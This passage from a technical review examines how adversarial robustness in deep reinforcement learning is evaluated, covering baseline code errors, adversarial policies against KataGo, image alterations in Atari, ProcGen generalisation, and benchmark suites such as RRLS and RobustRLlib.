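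Excluding ACoE avoids publishing a low score that only reflects a short training run, but it also means that Advis was not compared with a method whose paper reports better results than RADIAL and WocaR-RL. Listing ACoE in a separate row, with a longer training run, would have solved both problems.

The ACoE paper's scores can't fill the gap, because its attacks were much less thorough. Its PA-AD attackers each trained for 500 episodes, or at most 500,000 steps on these tasks, compared with 2 million steps for each of the 1,296 PA-AD attackers in 2026. Its baselines also performed differently before any attack. RADIAL's nominal return on Walker2d was 5,251, compared with 3,114 in the 2026 papers, another sign that the 2026 RADIAL agent learned badly.

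Equal tuning is harder to define than equal steps. The listed search for WocaR-RL has up to 324 combinations of settings, compared with 72 each for SA-PPO and RADIAL, yet WocaR-RL alone did worst on all three tasks. A large search can't make up for a missing essential part, but it can help a method that works. The search for RaC-SA has up to 432 combinations if the three values of $\eta$ count, so part of RaC-SA's advantage over SA-PPO may come from trying more settings.

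### Code that differs from the published method

A baseline's name doesn't always identify one algorithm. While rewriting the older defences for their software library, Andam and colleagues found several errors and omissions in the original code:

- One version of SA-PPO adds random noise to its gradient search for the most harmful observation. Because of a bug, the noise was too small early in training, so the search hardly moved and would have found almost nothing to penalise. Later programs copied this code, including those for ATLA and WocaR-RL.
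- WocaR-RL's code left out the weights that make its penalty count more in critical states. It also assumed an attack budget of 0.01 on every task when estimating the worst case, although the attacks in the tests use 0.05 to 0.15.
- RADIAL's code used a different loss from the one in its paper.
- PA-ATLA's code used a loss that its own paper recommends for discrete actions, even on tasks with continuous ones.

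The noise bug doesn't affect the 2020 SA-PPO scores discussed above, because they came from the convex relaxation version, which doesn't use this search.

The 2026 versions follow the published descriptions more closely in some ways and depart from them in others. The researchers implemented RADIAL's loss from the paper. They replaced WocaR-RL's fixed budget with one that grows to the full attack budget, and they introduced the same gradual increase for ATLA because they found that the agent needed it to converge. These choices are sensible, but they mean a change in a method's score since 2022 may come from the code rather than from stronger attacks. If the original WocaR-RL code applied its penalty without the missing weights, the 2026 row that most resembles it is WocaR-RL with SA-Reg, not WocaR-RL alone.

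Neither paper trains agents with the old and new code under otherwise equal conditions. Doing so for even one defence would show how much the corrections matter.

### A controlled example with PPO and TRPO

The comparison of PPO and TRPO by Engstrom and colleagues, with and without the extras in PPO's code, was controlled in this way. It gave these returns:

| Mean return | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
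|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with extras (standard PPO) | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without extras (standard TRPO) | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The usual comparison is between PPO with the extras and TRPO without them (the first and last rows), and PPO wins by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. When both algorithms have the extras, PPO's lead shrinks to 242 points on Walker2d and 47 on Hopper, and TRPO wins by 224 on Humanoid. When neither has them, their scores are within 100 points of each other on every task.

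PPO without clipping scored 13 per cent lower than standard PPO on Walker2d and 6 per cent lower on Hopper, but 3 per cent higher on Humanoid.

Even this experiment didn't tune everything equally. Standard PPO used a fixed set of extras from an existing codebase, while the searches for TRPO with extras and for PPO without clipping also covered which extras to use. TRPO also had a new schedule for its update size. Both advantages may have contributed to TRPO's win on Humanoid, and the researchers acknowledge that further tuning might improve standard PPO.

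The same design would work for Advis. It needs four agents built on one codebase: plain PPO, PPO with SA-Reg, PPO with Advis, and PPO with both. The 2026 papers report returns under attack only for PPO with SA-Reg and PPO with Advis.

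## Tests that training did not anticipate: Go opponents and altered Atari images

All 2,328 attackers in the 2026 tests falsified sensor readings within the budget that the defences had trained for, so the tests don't show how an agent will cope with an opponent that plays differently or a slightly tilted camera. In the board game Go, researchers trained new opponents that beat every defended program they tested. In Atari games, another study found that adversarially trained agents coped worse than ordinary ones with some simple changes to the screen image, though its conclusions are broader than its figures support.

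### The cyclic attack on KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo was the strongest open-source Go program when the study began. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and combines this with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move. By one estimate, KataGo's December 2023 network needs only 64 visits per move to play better than any human.

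*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an opponent that beat an earlier KataGo network in 97 per cent of games, even when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The opponent lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group of the opponent's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, but it does not evaluate the danger correctly until it is too late. Human amateurs see the threat easily and beat the opponent.

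The opponent trains against a frozen copy of KataGo, much as an SA-RL attacker trains against a frozen agent. Each time it wins often enough, it moves on to a copy that uses more search visits. It can query KataGo's network on any position but can't see the network's weights.

### Three defences and the opponents that beat them

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

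- KataGo's developer had been starting a small share of the program's practice games from cyclic positions since December 2022. The share was 0.08 per cent at first and later grew to a few tenths of a per cent.
- The researchers ran nine rounds of attack and defence themselves. In each round KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself, and then the opponent trained against the improved KataGo.
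- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. This tested whether the convolutional design caused the weakness.

The table shows the share of games the attacker won. The last column compares the new opponent's training compute, including that of any older opponent it started from, with the defended network's training compute.

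| Defence | Earlier attack | New opponent, 4,096 visits | New opponent, 65,536 visits | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | 3% | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | About 3% | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | Not listed | 78% | 467% |

The earlier attack is the original cyclic attack for the December 2023 network and for the transformer (at 512 visits). For the May 2024 network, it is the opponent that had won 65 per cent of its games against that network's predecessor. For the nine-round network, it is the opponent from round eight, which KataGo faced with 300 visits during training.

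All three defences appear successful when tested only against the earlier attacks, most clearly the May 2024 network. In February 2024 the developer had added positions from two new attacks to the training data. One was the 65 per cent attack. The other, which was not cyclic, tricked KataGo into giving away two stones in a position where the rules then stopped it from recapturing, and it won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. Against the May network, their win rates fell to 3 and 0 per cent respectively. The researchers then spent another 293 GPU-days (days of work for one V100 graphics processor) adapting an older cyclic opponent to the May network, and it won three quarters of its games at 4,096 visits.

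In 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* found that the first adversarially trained networks took more compute to beat, and suggested that much more adversarial training might make attacks infeasible. The networks of December 2023 and May 2024 had more than twice as much of this training and still lost most games to a new opponent at 4,096 visits.

### How much the Go defences helped

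The defences made KataGo harder to beat but did not make it robust to cyclic attacks. At 4,096 visits, the undefended network lost 97 per cent of games to an opponent that had trained for 2,223 GPU-days. The defended convolutional networks lost between 59 and 75 per cent at the same level of search, although their opponents had used between 3,671 and 7,337 GPU-days in total.

The compute ratios need careful reading because most of a network's training goes into learning Go rather than defence. The nine-round network's total of 28,296 GPU-days includes 21,681 that KataGo had already used before the first round. The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days, while the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Defending against a known opponent therefore takes much less compute than finding the next one. For the transformer, whose own training was short, adapting the old opponent took 409 GPU-days,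 or 73 per cent of the transformer's 563.

Tseng and colleagues define one kind of robustness as the least compute needed to train an opponent that wins a given share of games. As with the lowest return under attack on Hopper, experiments can only put an upper limit on this number, and that limit can be far too high. The opponents from rounds five, six and eight did badly against the networks they trained to beat, which made those three networks look robust. But the opponent from round nine beat all three, so the researchers think the earlier opponents had got stuck in training. Andam and colleagues ran into a related problem, because the best attack settings for one defence often failed against another.

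The round-nine opponent isn't a fully independent test either, because it descends from the opponents that the network had trained against. The researchers also trained two opponents without access to the intermediate networks. At 512 visits, these won 81 and 91 per cent of games against the nine-round network, using 5 and 9 per cent as much compute. At 4,096 visits, they won only 4 and 5 per cent, so the evidence that this network remains weak when it searches deeply comes only from the round-nine opponent.

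More training might have changed that, but nobody can tell from the training curves. The original cyclic opponent made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly learned a strategy that worked against deep search.

Apart from the stone-giving trick, the new opponents all used versions of the cyclic attack that differed in the size of the ring or the shape of the group inside it. A human who can beat one version can beat the others, but KataGo had to learn to beat each almost separately. Vinitsky and colleagues had seen a similar failure when they trained agents against one adversary and tested them against adversaries from other seeds.

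Convolutional networks alone don't explain this weakness, because a transformer had it too. The original opponent, which loses to amateurs, won 2.5 per cent of games against a transformer it had never played. A small convolutional network trained in much the same way was also highly vulnerable to the opponent that beat the transformer, so that opponent wasn't exploiting a weakness specific to transformers. The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, since KataGo trains only against an equally strong copy of itself and may never encounter a cyclic position. However, their transformer had only 16 layers, and they don't rule out that a much deeper one would withstand such attacks.

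Tseng and colleagues cite *ResTNet*, a 2024 paper by Wu and others, which tested a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. This network handled a set of positions from the original attack better than a convolutional network of similar size, but it was still vulnerable. Those positions belong in the "earlier attack" column, so they don't measure how the mixed network would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

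The nine rounds also weakened the network's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the defended network lost 66 per cent of games to the undefended KataGo network it started from. It still plays far above human level, so most users wouldn't notice, but a comparison of defences should report this drop in strength, just as MuJoCo papers report nominal return.

### Brightness, blur and rotation in Atari games

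In Go, the new opponents played by the same rules as the old ones. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) changed the kind of disturbance. An Atari agent receives the game as screen images, and most defences are designed for an attacker who can change each pixel by at most a small fixed amount. Korkmaz altered the whole image in ways that a badly adjusted camera or screen might.

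The simplest change applies the same contrast $\alpha$ and brightness $\beta$ to every pixel:

$$\hat{s}(i,j) = \alpha \, s(i,j) + \beta$$

The other alterations were a small rotation, a shift of a pixel or two, a change of perspective, compression artefacts, and a blur that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. None of them relies on knowledge of the agent. To check that the altered images still looked like the originals, Korkmaz used a standard measure of visual similarity based on the internal activity of an image-recognition network.

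The baseline was Double DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action and picks the highest. Korkmaz compared it with two defended versions, RADIAL and SA-DDQN. The SA-DDQN penalty is

$$\mathcal{R} = \max\Big\{ \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \Big[ \max_{a \ne a^*} Q(\hat{s}, a) - Q(\hat{s}, a^*) \Big], \; -c \Big\}$$

where $a^*$ is the best action for the true image $s$, and $B(s)$ is the set of false images within the budget. The penalty stops falling once $a^*$ leads every other action by a margin $c$ on all of those images. An image outside $B(s)$ doesn't enter the formula, so nothing in the training says how the agent should react to it.

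Korkmaz measured the impact of a change as the share of the achievable score that it destroys:

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{score}_{\text{altered}}}{\text{score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{score}_{\text{min}}}$$

An impact of 0 means no harm and 1 means total failure. For ordinary agents, simple image changes were about as harmful as a purpose-built attack. In the game BankHeist, rotating the image by 1.4 degrees had an impact of 0.997, compared with 0.982 for an attack that uses the agent's network to find the smallest image change that alters the agent's action.

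The table compares the three types of agent on the two games for which the paper prints figures:

| Impact (lower is better) | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: ordinary | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
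| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These figures don't show that ordinary training is more robust, because almost every agent fails almost completely. The one large difference on BankHeist favours SA-DDQN, which the blur hardly affected. Korkmaz reused the settings from the tests on ordinary agents, where they had caused heavy damage. Such settings can show whether a defence prevents this damage, but they are too harsh to show whether it makes an agent more fragile.

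The evidence for ordinary training comes from charts that vary the strength of each image change, where ordinary agents held up better over a wide range of brightness, contrast, rotation and compression. The difference was most striking for brightness. Raising $\beta$ to anywhere between 3.1 and 20 made the adversarially trained agent's performance collapse but had a negligible effect on the ordinary agent. At the harsher BankHeist setting in the table, with $\beta = 40$ and extra contrast, SA-DDQN does slightly better than the ordinary agent, so the ranking depends on how strong the change is.

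A brightness change of this size also exceeds the usual budget. Atari pixels normally run from 0 to 255, and Oikarinen and colleagues trained their defended Atari agents with a budget of one unit. If Korkmaz used the same scale and budget, even the smallest of these brightness changes is three times the maximum that $B(s)$ allows.

Korkmaz offers an explanation based on spatial frequency, which is high for fine detail and low for broad areas of light and dark. Gradient attacks add fine detail to an image, while changes of brightness or perspective mainly affect the low frequencies. Training against one kind of change might therefore leave an agent more exposed to the other. SA-DDQN's success on blurred images fits this idea, since blurring removes fine detail that the agent may have learned to ignore. RADIAL's failure on the same images fits it less well. The frequency analysis covers only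 the altered images, so it can't confirm what either agent had learned.

*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a follow-up, also reports that certified adversarial training, the family to which SA-DQN belongs, limits generalisation.

### RADIAL on unseen ProcGen levels

Oikarinen and colleagues had already tested generalisation differently, with more encouraging results. They used ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. They trained agents with plain PPO and with RADIAL on 200 levels of three games, then tested them on the full range of levels for 1,000 episodes per condition. The attack took ten gradient steps on every frame and changed each pixel by up to 5/255.

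| Return | Training levels, no attack | Unseen levels, no attack | Unseen levels, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot, PPO | 30.20 | 26.09 | 8.51 |
| FruitBot, RADIAL | 28.03 | 26.08 | 25.81 |
| CoinRun, PPO | 8.31 | 6.65 | 3.36 |
| CoinRun, RADIAL | 7.12 | 6.66 | 6.67 |
| Jumper, PPO | 8.69 | 4.22 | 3.15 |
| Jumper, RADIAL | 6.59 | 3.85 | 3.59 |

On FruitBot, the attack reduced PPO's return on unseen levels by two thirds and RADIAL's by 1 per cent, so RADIAL's protection carried over to levels it had not trained on. RADIAL did not improve performance on unseen levels when there was no attack. The two methods tied on FruitBot and CoinRun, and RADIAL was slightly behind on Jumper. The gap between training and unseen levels is often smaller for RADIAL because it scores lower on the training levels.

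This doesn't contradict the Atari study. The ProcGen tests used new levels with a familiar type of attack, while Korkmaz kept the same games and changed the type of disturbance. Neither study changed both, so these results don't show how RADIAL would handle a brighter FruitBot screen.

The attack on ProcGen may also have been weak. It perturbs the image to change the agent's action without checking whether the new action is worse, and RADIAL's return on the training levels of CoinRun rose from 7.12 to 7.34 under the strongest version. Results were less favourable at larger attack budgets. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) describes plain PPO as the most robust of the existing models on Jumper under attacks of at least 10/255, and reports that a new method more than doubled PPO's return.

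A claim about generalisation also needs a baseline designed to generalise, which the RADIAL experiments lacked. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its adversarial method with PPO and with DAAC, an algorithm designed to generalise to new levels. Each method was trained on 500 levels of each of eight ProcGen games at the hard setting.

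### Whether a defence answers for attacks it never mentioned

A designer of SA-DDQN could object that Korkmaz's test is unfair because the method is meant to resist small changes in each pixel, not rotation. A critic who can choose any disturbance afterwards will always find one that defeats a given defence. On this view, a fair comparison requires a stated threat model, and a result outside that model is no evidence against the method.

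The objection is right about the narrow claim, but papers often make a wider one as well. Oikarinen and colleagues open by citing self-driving cars and robotics and calling for agents that resist "adversarial (and non-adversarial) perturbation". In their limitations section, they say that the work "addresses only a specific axis of robustness" and that the method does not address changing environment conditions. They also warn that words like "robustness" and "certified defense" may mislead non-experts. A brightness test is fair if the introduction is taken as the claim, but failing it would not refute the narrower claim in the limitations section.

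A better reason to run such tests, even on a paper that claims very little, is that a defence can make the agent more sensitive to brightness than ordinary training would. Users need to know about this side effect, which leaves them worse off than a defence that simply doesn't help with brightness. Papers already report nominal return for a similar reason, although it also lies outside the threat model, because nobody wants a defence that ruins performance when no attack is running. A brightness column has the same justification, as long as it includes an ordinary agent for comparison.

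Korkmaz's own conclusion that state-of-the-art defences are "more fragile" than ordinary training is also a general claim, so the same standard applies. The evidence comes from a handful of image changes, and the ranking depends on how strong those changes are. It also lacks an obvious baseline, an agent trained on randomly brightened, blurred and rotated images. If such an agent handled both these changes and small pixel attacks, the trade-off would be a flaw of the two defences rather than a general consequence of robustness.

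The Go defences lost even to new opponents that stayed entirely inside the threat model. These opponents made legal moves, had the same access to KataGo's network as the original attacker, and mostly used the same trick.

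## Benchmarks across tasks and kinds of disturbance

The Go and Atari studies each tested only a few defences. A benchmark suite runs many methods on the same tasks and disturbances, so it can test combinations that single papers leave out, such as how a method built to resist false sensor readings performs when a robot's legs are heavier. Suites published since 2024 show that the ranking of methods often depends on how researchers summarise the results, and that part of a robust method's apparent gain can come from its base algorithm.

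### Average and worst-case return on one grid

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) is a suite of six MuJoCo tasks for testing agents under altered physics. Each task has several uncertainty sets, which give ranges for up to three physical parameters. In the largest set for the walking robot, friction runs from 0.1 to 4.0 (normally 0.7), torso mass from 0.1 to 5.0 (normally 3.53) and thigh mass from 0.1 to 6.0 (normally 3.93). The suite divides each range into steps and tests the agent on every combination of values. The lowest return on this grid is an estimate of worst-case performance, and the mean return is the measure of average performance.

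The researchers compared five training regimes. The baseline was TD3 (twin delayed DDPG), a more stable successor to DDPG, without disturbances. The others added domain randomisation, RARL's learned adversary, NR-MDP's adversary (which mixes its own action into the agent's) or M2TD3 to the same base algorithm. M2TD3, short for max-min TD3, trains directly for the worst physical parameters $p$:

1. The critic learns $Q(s, a, p)$, the expected return after action $a$ in state $s$ when the physics has parameters $p$.
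2. An adversary picks $p$ from the uncertainty set and follows the gradient towards values that lower $Q(s, \pi(s), p)$.
3. The agent follows the gradient of the same quantity in the opposite direction, towards actions that raise it.
4. Steps 1 to 3 repeat throughout training.

Every agent trained for 5 million steps, with ten seeds per method, on five of the six tasks. The scores below set TD3 to 0 and M2TD3 to 1 on each task and then average over the tasks:

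| Mean normalised score | Worst case | Average case |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

M2TD3 has the best worst-case score and domain randomisation has the best average, as their objectives would suggest. The difference is largest on Ant, where the agent trained with domain randomisation averaged 7,501 over the grid but scored 20 at its worst point, while M2TD3 averaged 5,577 and never scored below 2,323. RARL beat TD3 in the worst case on every task but had a lower average on three of the five.

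The test favours domain randomisation and M2TD3, which train on the same parameter ranges that the grid covers. NR-MDP's adversary alters actions but never changes mass or friction, so its poor scores show that resistance to altered actions didn't carry over to altered physics, not that the method fails against altered actions. The Hopper set lists a torso mass of at most 3.0, although the normal value is 3.53. If the table is right, the TD3 agent trained with a heavier torso than any in its Hopper tests.

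Zouitine and colleagues also ran RARL and NR-MDP against the adversaries each method had trained with. On HalfCheetah, NR-MDP scored 10,990 and RARL scored −74. On the physics grid, NR-MDP had a lower worst-case return (−819) than RARL (−212). The researchers warn against ranking the methods by their returns against their own adversaries, because the adversaries had different powers.

### How averaging over tasks can reverse a ranking

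Whether RARL or domain randomisation has the better worst-case performance in this comparison depends on how one averages. The table gives the same results as raw returns and as normalised scores:

| Worst case | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, raw | 20 | 2,211 | 245 | 64,887 | 1,318 | 13,736 |
| RARL, raw | 960 | −212 | 170 | 67,822 | 360 | 13,820 |
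| Domain randomisation, normalised | 0.06 | 1.07 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| RARL, normalised | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

RARL has a higher raw mean than domain randomisation but a lower normalised mean. Its raw mean is higher because of HumanoidStandup, where a humanoid must get up from the floor and returns are in the tens of thousands. RARL leads by 2,935 points on that task, which outweighs domain randomisation's combined lead of 2,516 on the other four. But HumanoidStandup returns have standard deviations above 20,000 across seeds, so RARL's lead there could easily be due to chance.

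Normalising stops a task from dominating just because its rewards are large. The formula is

$$\text{score} = \frac{v - v_{\text{TD3}}}{\lvert v_{\text{M2TD3}} - v_{\text{TD3}} \rvert}$$

where $v$ is the method's return. But a task where M2TD3 improved little on TD3 has a small denominator, which magnifies every other difference on that task. HumanoidStandup is such a task, relative to the size of its returns. NR-MDP scored −2.22 there and between −0.31 and −0.04 on the other four, so this one task accounts for three quarters of its average shortfall.

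A reader can guard against both problems by checking individual tasks. Domain randomisation beat RARL on three tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker) and lost on two (Ant and HumanoidStandup). That count describes the evidence better than either mean. The paper's text lists the first three tasks as RARL's wins, which contradicts its own figures.

### What Robust-Gymnasium adds

The RRLS comparison covers only altered physics. Robust-Gymnasium, the suite by Gu and colleagues, has more than sixty tasks, including tasks with robot arms, dexterous hands, humanoids, safety limits or teams of cooperating agents. A user picks a task, chooses whether to disturb the observations, actions or environment, and sets how often the disturbance occurs. The disturbance can come from random noise, an adversary, a change to the robot (such as longer legs) or a change to its surroundings (such as wind).

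The published experiments cover far less than the software allows. They test ten algorithms, four of them designed for robustness, and show most results as training curves. On HalfCheetah, PPO's return dropped quickly when the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to its observations or actions. The drop was larger when the noise appeared only after training.

Only two experiments compare robust methods with one another. In one, a robot arm must open a door whose distance and handle height vary together. In the other, the arm must lift an object whose position and colour vary together. RSC (robust state-confounded SAC) held up better than ATLA, which trains against false observations, and DBC, which learns a compact description of the state. But RSC is designed to stop an agent from relying on accidental correlations of this kind, so the tests suit it particularly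 well. Laixi Shi and Yuejie Chi also helped create both the suite and RSC. These results support RSC for correlated changes but are weak evidence of its general robustness.

The experiments also used a large language model as the adversary. The model received a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returned a false state. With noise limited to the range 0.2 to 0.8, it harmed PPO on Ant more than uniform random noise from the same range did, and attacking every 100 steps did more damage than attacking every 500. The comparison didn't include a gradient attack or a learned attacker, so it doesn't show whether a language model is a strong adversary or only more harmful than random noise.

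PCRPO, an algorithm that balances reward against safety in agents with a safety limit, did better on Walker2d with disturbances than without them. Pinto and colleagues had seen something similar with RARL, whose agents often earned more reward than the baseline even in undisturbed tests.

### Twenty algorithms on 220 settings

RobustRLlib, the library by Chen and colleagues, allows a much larger comparison of methods. Its main experiment runs 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms on 220 altered settings, with five seeds per algorithm and 20 episodes per setting. Further tests bring the total to 273 settings. Eight of the algorithms train online, by interacting with a simulator, and twelve train offline, from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Offline methods can't try new actions during training, so they have to estimate the consequences of actions missing from the recordings.

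Half of the 220 settings are for online methods and half for offline ones. Of the 220, 212 change physical properties such as gravity, body shape, motor strength or friction. The other eight interfere with actions in maze tasks. None falsifies observations. The main comparison therefore mostly measures robustness to altered physics, even for methods like ATLA that were designed for other kinds of disturbance.

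To compare tasks, the researchers convert each return $\bar{R}$ to a score

$$S = 100 \times \frac{\bar{R} - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

with fixed reference returns for each task. On the MuJoCo tasks, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 that of an expert. An extra 500 points of return are worth 15 points of score on Hopper but only 4 on HalfCheetah, whose expert earns far more. The upper reference also means different things on different tasks. In one maze it is the most goals the robot could physically reach, and in another it is what a standard offline algorithm achieved.

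The researchers average results over the settings within each physical factor, then over the factors within each task, and then over tasks with equal weight. This keeps the three walking and running tasks, which supply 144 of the 220 settings, from dominating the average. It also makes one setting of FetchReach, a robot-arm task with only eight settings, count three times as much as one setting of Hopper.

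Robust methods did better than standard ones on average at every level of disturbance. On the MuJoCo tasks, the mildest level changes a parameter by 10 per cent and the most severe by 40 per cent. Both groups' scores declined as the disturbance grew, and the robust group's lead fell from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1, its smallest, at the most severe.

Six of the 14 robust methods train online, compared with two of the six standard ones, and online and offline agents face partly different tasks. If all 20 methods counted equally, online methods would have to score more than 100 points higher than offline ones for this imbalance to produce the whole 10.3-point lead, and a gap that large is implausible. A 20-point gap would contribute about 2 points, and the choice of base algorithms matters more than this imbalance.

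### Gain over the base algorithm and gain over a pool

Chen and colleagues measure improvement from two reference points. One is the method's own base algorithm, so DR-SAC, which adds domain randomisation to SAC, is compared with plain SAC. The other is the average of all six standard algorithms, called the pool. For any method $m$, the two are related by

$$S_m - S_{\text{pool}} = (S_m - S_{\text{base}}) + (S_{\text{base}} - S_{\text{pool}})$$

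The first bracket is the improvement over the base algorithm. The second measures how well the base algorithm already performed, which does not depend on robust training.

| Family of robust methods | Gain over own base | Gain over the pool | Methods with a matching base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | +5.5 | +9.5 | 3 |
| Online, disturbed simulator | +6.6 | +9.6 | 2 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | +3.8 | +2.9 | 1 |
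| Offline, changed data | −0.1 | +7.6 | 1 |
| Offline, generated futures | +2.5 | +9.8 | 3 |

The last family has the largest gain over the pool. Its three methods learn a model of the physics, use it to generate possible futures and train the agent on them. All three build on IQL (implicit Q-learning), a standard offline algorithm, but beat it by only 2.5 points, so plain IQL must be about 7.3 points above the pool without any robust training. The 2.5-point gain is itself uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.3 to 4.9.

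The contrast is starker for the "changed data" family, which is 7.6 points above the pool even though its only method with a matching base, the offline version of RSC, did no better than plain IQL.

In the third row, the gain over the pool is smaller than the gain over the matching base because the two columns cover different methods. The matching-base column includes only the offline version of ATLA, while the pool column also includes RFQI and RORL, which have no matching base. If IQL is 7.3 points above the pool, offline ATLA is about 11 points above the pool, and RFQI and RORL must average about one point below it.

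The gain over the base algorithm is the better evidence that a robust technique helps. Neither column is ideal for choosing a method, because the realistic alternative is the best standard algorithm for the task rather than the average of six. The best algorithm also varies by task. Methods built on SAC generally did better on the MuJoCo tasks, while those built on PPO did better in one of the mazes and in a car-racing game.

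### What a method targets and where it does best

Another set of tests examined each kind of disturbance separately, using the same 22 Hopper settings for online and offline methods. Among the online methods, DR-SAC performed best under delayed actions and altered physics, and ATLA-SA performed best under false observations and altered actions. The best offline method varied with the kind of disturbance.

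Chen and colleagues conclude that the disturbance a method is designed for doesn't reliably predict where it will perform best. The online results support a milder version of this, because each winner led on the disturbance it was designed for but also had a second strength that its design didn't predict. All of these tests used a single robot, so the pattern may not hold for other robots.

The observation tests were also mild. The strongest attack was MAD, which had harmed SA-PPO far less than Robust Sarsa had. Its budget here was at most 0.05, compared with 0.075 in ATLA-SA's own training on Hopper, and nobody trained an attacker against the finished agents. The suite's version of MAD also requires a policy network without memory, but the winner, ATLA-SA, has a network with memory, so it is unclear how severely MAD tested it. The suite covers many more kinds of disturbance than the study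 with 2,328 attackers, but searches each far less thoroughly.

Real robots may face several disturbances at once. The researchers combined altered friction, mass and motor strength with pushes, noisy torques and delayed actions on Hopper, using ranges from a humanoid-robot project. They tested ATLA-SA and RORL, which they describe as the strongest online and offline methods. Delay alone reduced the score by about two thirds, because a hopping robot that reacts late falls over, and altered physics reduced it more. On Hopper and on a task where an arm pushes an object, the full combination lowered scores more than any single disturbance and left both agents with less than half their normal score.

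### The drawer task and the missing constraint

High returns can also hide unsafe behaviour. In one of the library's harder tasks, a Franka robot arm must open a drawer by more than 30 centimetres without straining its joints. Each episode has a safety budget for moving the joints too close to their limits. Each of the 14 test conditions sets one property, such as the drawer's damping or the arm's reaction delay, beyond the range used in training.

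| Drawer task | Episodes with the drawer open | Episodes within the safety budget |
|---|---|---|
| DR-PPO (domain randomisation) | 99.6% | 0% |
| SPiDR-PPO (domain randomisation, cost limit and caution penalty) | 99.6% | 84% |

SPiDR's caution penalty raises the estimated safety cost wherever randomly varied simulators give different predictions of what will happen next. Both methods used the same number of simulator steps, with three seeds each. They tie if only the first column of results is compared.

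The gap doesn't show that the caution penalty works, however. SPiDR's agent learned under a limit on joint strain, while DR-PPO's agent had no reason to avoid strain at all. The natural baseline is domain randomisation with the same cost limit but without the penalty, and it is missing. A fifth method, RAMU, has a cost limit but trains without randomised physics, so it can't fill the gap. (Laixi Shi is also a co-author of SPiDR.)

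A test with camera images suggests that the size of a disturbance is a poor predictor of how much it reduces performance. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, kept 95 per cent of its performance under altered gravity but only 33 per cent under the strongest blur. Changing the brightness altered the images about seven times as much as the blur did, but barely reduced performance.

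### Defences that do more harm than the attack

Some defences need no retraining because they filter observations before a trained agent receives them. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested such filters on agents trained with DQN, PPO and SAC. The tasks were LunarLander, in which a spacecraft must land gently, and Highway, from the HighwayEnv simulator. They tested six agents under four attack conditions (including no attack) and eight defence conditions (including no defence), running each of the 192 combinations for 600 episodes.

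The score is the agent's return averaged over attack budgets from 0 to 0.05, divided by its return with no attack or filter. A score of 1 means no loss. The table shows three of the filters under FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step:

| Score under FGSM | No filter | Moving average | Outlier clipping | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN | 0.793 | 0.805 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
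| LunarLander, PPO | 1.282 | 0.825 | −16.6 | −11.7 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 0.967 | 0.970 | −0.862 | −0.633 |
| Highway, DQN | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| Highway, PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.002 | 0.541 | 0.318 | 0.153 |

The attack did not reduce the SAC agent's return on Highway, but adding the attack detector cut it by 85 per cent. The detector replaces each observation it flags as suspicious with the last one it did not flag, so a false alarm leaves the agent driving on old information. Almost all of the loss must come from the detector, so this defence would also severely reduce the agent's nominal return.

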